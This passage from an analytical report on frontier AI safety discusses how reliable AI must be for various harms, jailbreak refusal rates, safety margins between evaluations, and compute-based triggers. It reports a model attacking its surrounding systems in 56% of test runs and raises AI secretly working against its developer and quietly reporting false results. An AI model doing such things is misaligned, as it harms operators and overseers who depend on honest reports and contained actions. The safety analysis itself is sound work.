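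The most important objection concerns harms that need many steps. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, one attempt at the whole task succeeds about 1% of the time. If the attacker can check each step and try it up to three times, the chance rises to 85%. But if the attacker can't tell which step went wrong until the end, each new attempt has to start from the beginning and still has about a 1% chance of success.

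A lot depends on how quickly and cheaply someone can tell whether a step worked. An attacker can test software on their own copy and see the result almost at once. Laboratory work takes days or weeks to produce a result, costs money, and can harm the person doing it. In its biology safeguards, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with several steps, so one answer that slips through matters less.

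The table gives rough judgments of how reliable AI would have to be for different harms:

| Harm | Cost of a failed try | Feedback | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in a copy of some software | A little computing time | Almost immediate | Very low |
| Breaking into a closely watched network | May alert the defenders | Fast | Moderate |
| Developing a biological weapon | Materials, weeks of work, risk of arrest | Slow | Fairly high |
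| An AI secretly working against its developer for months | Discovery, which ends the attempt | Often none | Very high |

The argument from repeated tries is therefore strongest for cyber attack, and OpenAI confirmed a Critical threshold there first. That fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because developers train models heavily on programming, which could explain the order by itself.

AI research fits neither end of the table. A company that runs a hundred experiments and keeps the best one doesn't need very reliable AI. But a company that wants to replace its researchers needs AI that chooses good experiments and doesn't quietly report false results. OpenAI's High level describes AI that assists researchers, and its Critical level describes AI that fully automates their work, so a long wait between the two would not be surprising. METR also estimates that Anthropic's models are improving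 1.9 times as fast as before, which is well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition, though the two measures differ.

The danger also depends on how many people try to use a capability. One that helps one attacker in a thousand is harmless if ten people want to use it but serious if a million do. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses test results to estimate how many deaths a year lone attackers might cause, with a range for each estimate. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the numbers, and the paper stresses how thin the underlying evidence is.

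### Safeguards need the nines

If an attacker can try many times, a safeguard has to hold every time. In one test, OpenAI counts its model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in n attempts, a reliability threshold like the one for cars.

OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of hard attempts to extract forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the previous model. If attempts were independent and there were no other safeguards, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. To have a 95% chance of withstanding 1,000 attempts, a model would need to refuse 99.995% of them. OpenAI adds classifiers, monitoring and account bans for this reason. The jailbreak attempts in its tests are also far harder than ordinary requests.

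Like other testers, safety researchers also have difficulty proving that a failure rate is low. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning that a lack of failures in its tests does not show reliability in other settings.

This makes the comparison with self-driving cars more worrying. Dangerous abilities may arrive before the protections against them if the abilities need only a low success rate and the protections need a very high one.

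### Planning without a date

If a government had relied on the experts in the institute's study and required stronger biological safeguards from 2030, the rule would have taken effect five years after AI passed the virology test. A date can still be useful as a backstop if the rule requires safeguards from that date or when a test shows they are needed, whichever comes first.

Most developers rely on regular testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares safety policies, of which nine cover how often to test and eight set conditions for halting development. A company that tests only periodically also needs a safety margin, because a model can cross a threshold between tests. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

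The trend formulas give a rough idea of how far is enough. If T is the time between tests plus the time needed to put safeguards in place, v is the yearly progress and K is its volatility, a margin of

vT + 2K√T

leaves only a small chance of crossing the threshold unprepared. Fast-improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data have a K of about 0.8v. With T at three months, the margin is then about one full year of average progress. Cutting T to one month still leaves it at more than six months, because sudden jumps don't shrink in proportion to the interval. If AI progress is much steadier than cost data suggest, three months of progress would be enough for the longer interval. Not knowing where the threshold lies adds directly to the margin.

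These numbers would have mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High for AI research, partly because it scored 78% on a set of real debugging tasks, below the company's threshold. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released a model that it rated High.

A company can also leave a margin by treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule that out. It then doesn't have to pick an exact date, but the precautions can delay development and inconvenience users. After the Hugging Face incident and the August finding about Astra, OpenAI slowed its work on new models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, a longer hold on the largest planned run, and monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI also warned users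 that its checks would sometimes stop legitimate work. A company that took this step years too early would bear these burdens for nothing, and it might lose customers to a rival that didn't.

Google DeepMind (2025) applies some protections before a model reaches a critical capability level, and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked" capability levels. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new levels an improvement but notes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. Every safety margin a company sets for itself has this weakness, because the company that decides whether a model is close to a threshold also loses money if it is.

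Laws often use training compute as the trigger instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, relies on compute thresholds in a way that its Preparedness Framework does not. A developer knows beforehand how much compute it will use, so it knows whether a model will be covered. But if algorithms keep improving at their present pace, in two years a developer could match the ability of a model at the legal threshold with about a ninth of the compute, and the rule would not apply. The largest models would still be covered, because their compute is growing faster than algorithms are improving.

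In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed another trigger. It argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, whatever the model's test scores. A company always knows when it is about to continue a run, so this rule needs no forecast of when a capability will arrive. Somebody must still judge whether the documentation is good enough, and OpenAI acknowledges that making it as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.
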